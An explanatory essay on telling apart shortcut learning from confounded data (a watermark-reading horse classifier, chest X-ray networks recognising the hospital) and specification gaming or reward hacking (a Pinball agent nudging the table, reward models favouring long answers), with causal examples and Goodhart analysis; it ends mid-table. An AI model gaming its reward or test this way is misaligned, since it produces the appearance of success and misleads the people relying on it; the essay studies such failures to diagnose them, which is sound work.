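# Telling apart failures from confounded training data and failures from gaming a flawed objective

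## The two kinds of failure and the causal terms needed to compare them

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples or by trial and error, and the training procedure uses a score to measure how well the system is doing. Training can go wrong in two ways even when the code has no errors. The examples may share a pattern that does not hold elsewhere, so that the system learns the pattern instead of the task. Or the score may reward something other than what the designers wanted, so that the system learns to raise the score. In both cases the system scores very well but behaves wrongly, and researchers often describe the two failures in the same words.

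Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a case of each kind of failure. Clever Hans was a horse that supposedly could count but in fact read the faces of the people who questioned him. The first system sorted photographs by what they showed, and it recognized horses well. The researchers computed heat maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a decision. The maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" classification considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from car to horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from an automatic crawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the horse pictures in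 particular often came with a copyright watermark.

The other system played the Atari video game Pinball and outscored people. It brought the ball close to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. It never used the flippers. A physical pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves, but the system had found nudges that the game's software allowed.

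Lapuschkin and colleagues say that people would consider both behaviours cheating. Yet "horse" was the correct answer for every tagged photograph of a horse, so the marking was sound and the trouble lay in which photographs the system saw. The Pinball agent trained on the very game it was meant to play, and there the trouble lay in paying for points when the designers wanted pinball. (Someone who wanted only points would have no complaint.)

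### Data, score and goal

The photographs and their labels are the classifier's *training data*. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise its *score*, the number that training actually rewards. The classifier's score is the number of its answers that match the labels, and the Pinball agent's score is its points in the game. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anything measures it. When a system takes actions, as a game player does, researchers call its score a reward and its rule for choosing actions a *policy*.

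A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal, and designers often have little choice but to use one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when a player has done this. But agents succeed so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for success alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

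A *shortcut* is a rule that earns a good score on the training data without doing the intended task. The labels on the horse photographs didn't specify what makes something a horse, so a system could score well by detecting either the tag or the animal. Lapuschkin and colleagues also took a neural network already trained on other images and trained it further on the same photographs. It too reached high accuracy, but its heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag had almost no effect on it. The accuracy figures did not reveal this difference between the two systems. The network still used shortcuts for other images, recognizing some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edge of the picture. Much larger systems still have this problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models that link images with text for their reliance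 on backgrounds and similar cues, and found that the size and curation of the training data were the more reliable predictors of robustness.

The horse classifier's failure comes from *data confounding*, where the score is right but the training data let a shortcut do as well as the intended rule. The Pinball agent's failure comes from a *specification fault*, where the score departs from the intended goal in cases the system can reach. *Specification gaming* is behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting a specification fault.

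This division requires separating the score from the cases it grades, which not everyone does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes making few errors on the training images as a proxy for classifying any image correctly. On that reading, the horse classifier also optimized a proxy, and every failure on new pictures becomes a failure of specification. One can use the term this way consistently, but doing so obscures the fact that each mark was correct. The paper's example of Amazon's résumé-screening tool fits the word "proxy" better. The tool learned from the résumés of people Amazon had hired, and it penalized phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The labels recorded past hiring decisions, but the company wanted to know who was a strong candidate, so the marks themselves were flawed, even though the problem came from the data.

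### Causes, confounders and interventions

A shortcut depends on a correlation, and a *causal graph* shows the several ways a correlation can arise. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the first causes the second directly, not through other variables in the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which the gas level affects the flame and the flame affects how well done the meat is.

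An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes but leaving every other causal link unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the arrows that point into the variable. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it has intervened on the flame. The meat will cook, but the gas knob won't move, because the effects of an intervention only travel forward along the arrows. The notation do(X) means that X was set rather than merely observed.

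Two variables can be correlated with no arrow between them if they share a cause, called a *confounder*. (*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) points out that this simplifies a stricter definition, which concerns the smallest set of variables one must adjust for to isolate an effect.) Suppose half of all days in a town are sunny. A resident wears shorts on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days, and buys ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days. The weather affects both habits, and neither habit affects the other.

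Shorts are nevertheless a good sign of ice cream. The resident wears them on half of all days (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and nine in ten of those days are sunny, so

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

On days without shorts the figure is 0.26. Now suppose that someone hides the resident's trousers, so that shorts are the only option whatever the weather. This cuts the arrow from sun to shorts, and the shorts stop carrying any news about the sky:

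P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

Hiding the shorts instead would also give 0.50, so shorts have no effect on ice cream, even though the observed figures differ by 0.48.

The 0.74 can also fail to hold without any meddling. Suppose a second town has people with the same habits, but the sun shines there on only 10% of days. The counts over a thousand days are as follows.

| | Sunny days in shorts (with ice cream) | Other days in shorts (with ice cream) | Share of shorts days with ice cream |
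|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 450 (360) | 50 (10) | 0.74 |
| First town, trousers hidden | 500 (400) | 500 (100) | 0.50 |
| Second town | 90 (72) | 90 (18) | 0.50 |

A system that learned 0.74 in the first town would overestimate by almost half in the second. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is later used on. The two values of 0.50 agree only because of the numbers chosen; hiding everyone's trousers in the second town would give 0.26.

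The 0.74 is still the right prediction for anyone who stays in the first town and leaves the wardrobe alone. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of boxers, who typically do not wear glasses. Boxing is therefore good evidence of decent eyesight, but boxing lessons will not improve anyone's vision. Ordinary training methods assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and an intervention breaks that assumption.

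### Selection, and shortcuts without a confounder

Correlations can also come from *selection*, which means keeping only the cases that meet some condition. For example, if half of a population is musical, half is athletic, and the two traits are independent, a club that admits anyone with at least one of them will contain a correlation. Every member who is not musical is athletic, but only half of the musical members are. Selection can remove correlations too.

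In the graph, each trait has an arrow into admission, and a common effect like this is called a *collider*. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives a medical example. Even if ear infections and throat infections are independent, a visitor to an ear, nose and throat clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because something brought them there. Unlike a confounder, which misleads researchers when they fail to account for it, a collider misleads them when they hold it fixed. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that they can do this without noticing, just by studying the people who ended up in their sample. Any dataset of hospital patients or of pictures found online has been selected in some such way.

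So a shortcut need not involve a confounder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces some shortcuts to correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds mostly appearing in front of water, and others to distorted sampling, such as photographers' tags. The horse tags could fit either description. Perhaps certain photographers both liked horses and marked their work, which would make the photographer a confounder, or perhaps the crawl happened to collect an unrepresentative set of pictures. The classifier would have learned the same rule in both cases.

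The survey also mentions a plain chain, A → B → C, in which a variable predicts its neighbour through a real causal link. For example, an infection causes a fever, and the fever raises the reading on a thermometer. The reading predicts the fever well until somebody holds the thermometer against a lamp. Nothing confounds the two; the prediction runs from effect to cause, so it fails when something else sets the effect. An attacker can also plant a shortcut by adding training images that pair a small coloured patch with a chosen label. The name "data confounding" covers all of these cases, so it is looser than the causal term "confounding". Some machine-learning papers also call the shortcut feature itself, the tag or the patch, a "confounder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sensibly recommends against this, because the tag is an effect of the hidden cause.

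### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal correlation that comes from coincidence or a confounder. Machine-learning researchers mean several other things by the term. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 65 papers, 49 randomly sampled from the literature and 16 frequently cited, and found four reasons researchers gave for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it does harm.

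These reasons can disagree with the statistical definition and with each other. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable enough to predict tides. Similarly, a background of water is an irrelevant cue for naming the type of bird but a relevant one for naming its habitat. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer intends and is rarely a property of the data alone. That seems right for most uses of the term in machine learning, and it explains why nobody can find shortcuts by inspecting a dataset without knowing what the system is for.

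Formal definitions do not settle which features are spurious, because they also differ. For example, a horse's tail is spurious under some definitions but not others. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, counts as spurious any pairing in which an attribute changes the probability of a label in the training data. Applied literally to images, this definition includes the tail and every other useful feature of a horse. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the term for features that are predictive but not causally necessary for the concept. A horse that has lost its tail is still a horse, so the tail is spurious under this definition too. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) reserves the term for associations that reflect no real causal relationship. Horses grow tails because they are horses, so the tail is not spurious under this definition.

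### "Reward hacking" as a name for both failures

Terms for gaming a flawed objective also vary. Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably, for an agent that finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for an agent that does well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one. It distinguishes this from *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent trained on correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Goal misgeneralization in an agent corresponds to the classifier's reliance on the tag.

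Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list goal misgeneralization among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking. This fits poorly with their own account, in which reward hacking requires an imperfect proxy, because an agent can misgeneralize after training on a flawless reward. They say reward hacking also includes the amplification of surface traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success. Apart from the word "amplification", that description also fits the horse tag.

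At least with language models, the overlap arises because the score used in training can come from a model that was itself trained on data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of reward hacking in which a language model writes long explanations because its *reward model* associates length with quality. A reward model learns from human judgements and then provides the score for training another model. If good answers in its own training data tended to be long, it may have learned length as a shortcut, which is data confounding. The language model is then trained on the flawed score, which is a specification fault. "Reward hacking" correctly describes the language model's behaviour but doesn't explain how the score came to be wrong.

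Some authors instead distinguish the terms by when the exploit occurs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for exploiting flaws in its assigned task during deployment. The paper adds that the deployed behaviour may often be a product of the earlier reward hacking, so the same behaviour can be called reward hacking in training and specification gaming in deployment.

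## A causal test for separating the two

Because researchers use the names so differently, it is safer to classify a failure by asking what change would have prevented it. A *case* is an input together with the system's response, such as a photograph and the answer "horse", or a stretch of Pinball and the agent's moves. Let V be the intended value of a case, meaning how good it is by the designers' own standard, and let S be the score it earns. P0 is the distribution of cases in training. An agent generates its own cases as it learns, so for an agent, P0 is the distribution of cases it met under its *base policy*, the one it started from. Pπ is the distribution of cases the trained system reaches under its policy, π.

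Three questions then narrow down the fault:

1. Does S match V on the training cases?
2. Does S match V on every case the system can reach?
3. Did an outside change break the correlation that the system relied on, or did the system's own optimization break it?

S matches V if better cases get higher scores. The horse classifier's labels were correct in training and would be correct on other pictures too. A Ferrari with the tag added would be labeled "not a horse", so the classifier would be marked wrong for answering "horse". The tag stopped predicting horses when somebody chose different pictures. In the Pinball agent's clumsy early play, higher scores presumably went with better pinball. That stopped once the agent's search for points led it to the nudge.

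If S departs from V in training or in any situation the agent can reach, there is a specification fault. If S matches V in all of these situations, the fault probably lies in the data. This diagnosis does not depend on who broke the correlation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for chopping trees and felled the whole forest, because chopping faster had always earned more reward while it was still bad at chopping. The reward was correct, but the agent's own actions changed the situations it faced (a *self-induced shift*).

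The test combines distinctions that several authors drew separately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) gives each of its test environments a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. When the two differ, it calls the problem one of specification. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps this division and uses "robustness" for problems in which the two are the same. The question of who broke the correlation resembles one that Mateusz raises in a post for Convergence Analysis. A causal model can fail because the world changed between learning and acting, or because acting on the model spoiled it. He adds that, strictly speaking, setting a variable cannot change the true causal graph. When it seems to, the assumed graph was incomplete. The Pinball designers, for example, presumably left out nudges that would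 not be allowed on a real table.

One problem with asking about every reachable case is that S may have no definite value on cases nobody scored. If the score is a program, one can run it on those cases. If it came from people's judgements, *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that there may be many reasonable ways to extend it to a very different setting. Also, a score that nobody computed during training cannot have influenced what the system learned, so it helps to have a test that changes the training itself.

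### How a correct score can teach the wrong rule

Shah and colleagues explain why a correct score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Training searches a family of functions from inputs to outputs for one that scores well on the training data. If two of these functions both score well there but give different answers on later data, the score cannot distinguish them. Which one training finds depends on the procedure's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendencies to find some functions before others, and on chance, such as the random numbers training starts from. Something like this happened with the horse photographs, where one system learned the tag and another, trained further on the same pictures, learned the horse and rider.

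A system that learns the wrong function may simply break, like an agent that gets stuck when researchers flip its view upside down. Goal misgeneralization is a narrower kind of failure. Shah and colleagues require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally.

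### The repair test

Researchers can find out which fault caused a failure by retraining the system twice, changing one thing each time. In the first run, they keep the score but resample the data so that the suspected cue and the correct outcome are independent. In the second, they use the original data but correct the score so that S equals V on all of it. They then test both retrained systems on the cases where the original failed.

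Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show horses. Twenty of the horse pictures carry a tag and no other picture does, so every tagged picture shows a horse. Pasting the tag onto 180 of the 900 pictures without horses leaves 20 horses among 200 tagged pictures. That is one in ten, the same as in the whole collection, so the tag no longer helps predict whether a picture shows a horse. A classifier trained on these pictures would gain nothing by using it. Correcting the score instead would change nothing, because every label was already right.

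The results should be the opposite for the Pinball agent. Starting the ball from a wider range of positions would leave the reward for nudging the table unchanged, so the agent should keep doing it. Removing the reward for points won by shaking the table would stop the nudging.

The idea of changing the score to see what happens comes from *Outer vs inner misalignment*, which suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The repair test needs a stricter rule: "correcting" the score must mean only making it equal to V. Otherwise the test would tell us little, because changing the rewards enough can prevent almost any misbehaviour. For example, a heavy penalty for using the lower left corner would fix the horse classifier, even though its labels were never wrong.

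| Resampling the data works | Correcting the score works | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Data confounding |
| No | Yes | Specification fault |
| Yes | Yes | Two faults, neither enough alone; or the resampling removed the wrongly scored cases |
| No | No | Two faults, each enough alone; or a cause elsewhere |

Suppose that an essay marker scores long essays slightly too high, and that the long essays in the training data also happen to be better. Either influence might be too weak to teach a system to pad its essays, while the two together are strong enough. Removing either one then stops the padding. But resampling the data can also stop it by accident, if the new sample leaves out the essays that the marker scored too high. The marker is then as unreliable as before. Before concluding that both faults mattered, it helps to check the marker's scores on the discarded essays.

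If the marker heavily over-rewards length and the correlation in the data is also strong, either flaw is enough to teach padding. Repairing only one won't stop it, so the investigator has to repair both at once to detect this case. If that also fails, the investigator may have picked the wrong cue, or the learning procedure may be unable to find the intended rule. The score may also be wrong only on cases that never came up in training. The existing data would then contain nothing to correct, and the system would need new cases with correct scores.

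Retraining a system once is weak evidence, since chance can decide which of two equally good rules it learns. Each repair needs several runs, which take little compute for a small classifier but a great deal for a large language model. For large models, the test is often a way to reason about a failure, or something to try on a smaller version of the model.

A system trained in stages needs the test at each stage, because each stage has its own data, its own score and its own V. Take the language model whose reward model favours long answers. A different mix of prompts will not stop the padding, since length pays on every prompt, but a corrected score will. With the reward model the results are reversed. If the human judgements it learned from were sound, correcting them changes nothing, while adding good short answers and bad long ones breaks the link between length and quality. The result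 for the reward model is the more useful one, because it tells the developers how to get the corrected score that the language model needs. (If the human judges themselves favoured length, the reward model has a specification fault as well.)

### Four ways a measure stops working

The best-known account of how S and V diverge is Goodhart's law, named after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) split the law into four mechanisms and illustrated them with height as a proxy for basketball skill. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each mechanism a simple model.

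*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties is probably worse than the best player, who was only 6′3″. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever else raises it. In causal terms, the score is a collider because V and the error both have arrows into it.

*Extremal* Goodhart also involves selection, but the selection goes far enough to reach cases where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the relationship itself changes at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above its design range. In the second, one rule holds throughout, but somebody fitted too simple an approximation to a narrow range of data. That approximation is a fault in the learning,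 so a score learned this way can become a specification fault for whatever optimizes it later.

*Causal* Goodhart involves confounding or reverse causation. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practising. Garrabrant observes that this variant disappears if one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising the proxy. Likewise, selecting days on which the resident chose shorts finds more ice cream, but forcing the resident into shorts does not. Manheim and Garrabrant add that one can intervene on a common cause of the measure and the goal, on a link between them, or on the measure itself, as a teacher does by altering grades.

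*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with different aims. Aspiring professionals lie about their height, and in a possibly legendary story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Both the lying and the breeding intervene on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore treat this variant as other agents triggering the earlier mechanisms, which adds a motive but no new way for a correlation to fail.

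The taxonomy covers the Pinball agent fairly well, since its search for points led to extreme cases in which points no longer meant good play. It is less useful for the horse classifier, because nobody was optimizing tags. The tag looked informative in the training photographs but wasn't informative in others. The researchers pasted a tag onto a Ferrari to expose this shortcut. That intervention resembles causal Goodhart, but it doesn't explain how the classifier acquired the shortcut.

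### Optimizing is a form of selection

A simple calculation shows that regressional Goodhart can occur with no intervention and no adversary. Let S = V + E, where E is the error in the score, and V and E are independent and standard normal (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Suppose we draw some cases at random and keep the one with the highest score.

The expected maximum of 10 standard normal draws is about 1.54. S is the sum of two such variables, so its standard deviation is √2, and the best of 10 scores averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. V and E have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of the best score on average, and the winner's V averages about 1.09. For 1,000 draws, the expected maximum is about 3.24, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The best score then averages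 4.58, and the winner's V about 2.29.

Harder selection finds better cases, but their scores are also more inflated by error, and the gap between S and V grows from 1.09 to 2.29. V and E are unrelated across all cases, but among cases with the same high score, any increase in V means an equal decrease in E. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model and attributes the effect to selection bias.

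*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this should hardly be called Goodhart's law, because the measure still works and the seven-footer is a better pick than a shorter stranger. The objection is fair for normal errors. A designer who knew that the errors were normal and independent of V could keep optimizing and would only need to discount the result.

Other kinds of error are much worse. Suppose instead that S equals V exactly, except that one case in a thousand triggers a bug that adds an enormous number to its score, and these numbers vary so widely that the case with the largest one always wins. If no case in a batch triggers the bug, the case with the highest V wins. Otherwise the winner is effectively random, with an average V of 0. The chance that none of n cases triggers the bug is 0.999ⁿ, so the winner's average V is 0.999ⁿ times the expected maximum of n standard normal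 draws.

| Cases to choose from | Winner's V, normal errors | Winner's V, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The buggy score is the better of the two up to a hundred cases. Someone who checked a hundred cases by hand would have a 90% chance of finding no error. Checking only whether S matches V on the training cases is therefore dangerous, because a search through ten thousand cases will almost certainly find the bug.

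*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose V and E are independent, and E is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) with a sufficiently heavier tail than V. Then, as the threshold t rises, the average V of cases with S ≥ t falls back to the average V of all cases. This happens because a very large sum of heavy-tailed terms usually comes from one very large term, which here is the error. If E instead has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average V of cases with S ≥ t rises without bound.

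*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises against optimizing too hard when errors are heavy-tailed, but recommends optimizing freely when they are light-tailed. The advice for light tails depends heavily on the errors being independent of V. Kwa and colleagues describe a score with normally distributed errors when V is between −1 and 1, and no errors otherwise. The score is right on average at every level of V, and its errors have light tails. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling cases with large positive errors, so hard selection cannot push the average V above 1, although much better cases exist. The researchers sampled two openly available reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, but they think independence probably fails in practice.

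Selection can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when further optimization is useless and strong Goodhart when it makes things worse, and they find the strong form when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. They suggest that, with thick-tailed errors, selecting the top candidates can be counterproductive if the share kept is below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. That share is nearly half of all candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and gives an example in which large errors occur where the goal is low. In that example, the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises, and it falls faster when the error's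 tail is lighter. The weight of the tail is therefore a useful warning only if one also knows something about which cases have large errors.

### Is every failure a failure of specification?

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The post uses "specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Under this definition, the Flickr crawl was part of the specification that the horse classifier satisfied, and data confounding is another way of specifying a task badly.

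*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* turns this into a general argument. If a system does well in training and badly in use, then the training objective and environment together failed to express what the designers wanted. If the training procedure also found the best-scoring system, the objective and environment are the only possible causes of the failure. The essay's main example is evolution, which "trained" humans in a world without contraceptive pills and so never penalized a willingness to take them. A commenter replied that training conditions never match the real world exactly, so under this definition practically every problem would be an outer alignment failure. The author later added that the narrower definitions are also a reasonable way to classify failures.

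The argument is valid given its definition, which suits a designer who wants to take responsibility for the whole set-up and can even be the more natural one. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Fixing the simulator's physics or rewarding only proper steps would presumably stop this, and it matters little which of these is called the specification. But someone who decides that the horse classifier's specification was bad still has to choose between relabelling the photographs, which would be wasted effort, and collecting different ones. The repair test works just as well under the broad definition, where it identifies which part of the specification to change.

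### Is every failure a distribution shift?

Gaming a flawed objective can also be seen as a failure on unfamiliar cases, which removes the distinction. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal on the cases they have looked at. Optimization then leads to cases they haven't looked at, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant compare extremal Goodhart to out-of-sample prediction. Seen this way, the Pinball agent and the horse classifier both faced cases unlike the ones that justified trusting them.

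This description is true even in the calculation with normal errors, where the winners are an unusual sample of all the cases. But it omits whether more training would help, and new cases help only when they are scored correctly. If the horse classifier is trained on the new photographs with correct labels, it will tend to stop using the tag, because relying on it now lowers its score. If the Pinball agent trains for another thousand hours under the same scoring, it will get better at nudging, because the new cases give it more opportunities to exploit the flawed score.

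The tree-chopping agent is a useful check because its own behaviour caused the shift and its reward was correct. It kept training under the same reward, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave enough trees standing for the forest to recover. However, a correct reward can only retrain the agent if there are still trees to earn reward from. When Shah and colleagues changed the rules so that an empty forest never grew back, the agent still cut down every tree, and further training could not bring them back.

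## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognized the hospital

Medical imaging has some of the best-documented cases of data confounding, because researchers can often find out which hospital or scanner an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested them at hospitals that had supplied no training images. The 158,323 X-rays came from three hospital systems: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

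### What the hospital alone predicted

Zech and colleagues measured performance by *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The network gives each image a score, with higher scores for images that seem more likely to show pneumonia. The AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

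Suppose a classifier ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia in the two collections, and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 without it. If one image with pneumonia and one without were drawn at random, the classifier would rank the pair correctly about 73% of the time and incorrectly about 2% of the time. In the remaining 25% of pairs, both images would come from the same collection, so this rule would not rank them.

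| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Ranking by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Correct |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

The AUC is 0.731 plus half of 0.252, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried such a classifier on their test images, and it reached 0.861.

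The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower on images from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) and from NIH alone (0.733). The pooled figure is higher because most of the sick-healthy pairs in the pooled images consist of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, and the network can rank those correctly by recognizing the hospital. The 0.931 therefore overstated how well the network classified X-rays from anywhere, and its performance in Indiana wasn't unusually poor.

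A network trained to tell the hospitals apart misidentified only 14 of 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, which often differed by hospital. But the clues were spread across much of the image. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

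### Changing only the disease rate

A network can identify the hospital without using that information to predict pneumonia. To find out whether the correlation between hospital and disease mattered, Zech and colleagues varied it directly. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every cohort overall, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied.

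| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The performance gap between the familiar hospitals and the new one almost disappeared when the familiar hospitals had equal pneumonia rates in the training data. The gap returned when one hospital's rate was nine times the other's, which the researchers round to ten, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia. A developer who saw only the first AUC column would have chosen the training data that led to the worst performance in Indiana.

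The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and from 0.548 to 0.752 for the 9%-and-1% cohort. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that unequal rates inflate results at the training hospitals, but weaker evidence that equal rates improve results elsewhere. The balanced network also did worse in Indiana than the original network, which scored 0.815 despite the confounding. The original was trained on over 100,000 images, and the benefit of the extra data probably outweighed the harm from the confounding.

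*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in finer steps. Photoacoustic imaging fires laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound. The researchers trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease in the legs from images taken by two devices of the same model, and varied the correlation between device and disease. With no correlation, the classifiers did about equally well on both devices. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, and at a perfect correlation the classifiers relied entirely on the device. Although the researchers had corrected the images for known differences between the devices, a network could identify the device every time.

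### How hospital and disease become linked

Two causal paths lead into a chest X-ray:

- pneumonia → shadows on the lungs → image
- hospital → scanner and markers → image

The correlation between pneumonia and the hospital may be due to *confounding by site*, in which the hospital affects both the look of the image and the label. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. The hospital therefore caused both the scanner marks on its images and some of its positive labels.

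The other possibility is *selection of patients into sites*, in which illness affects where and how a patient gets an X-ray. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. In this case the marks that a portable scanner leaves on an image are an indirect effect of severe illness, which leads to admission and then to a portable scan.

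This can happen within a single hospital. Among Mount Sinai's portable scans, pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), and a network told the two departments' scans apart without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they examined the images by hand.

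A shortcut that depends on one hospital's labelling habits should fail elsewhere, but one based on the scanner may pass an external test, because many hospitals use portable scanners for very sick patients. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patient in the emergency room, who needs the diagnosis most. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on images with chest tubes and 0.770 on images without.

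### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) describe a network that detected fractures in hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They then balanced the test images, rather than the training images, by pairing each fracture image with a fracture-free image from a similar patient, and tested the same network on the matched sets.

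| Variables matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
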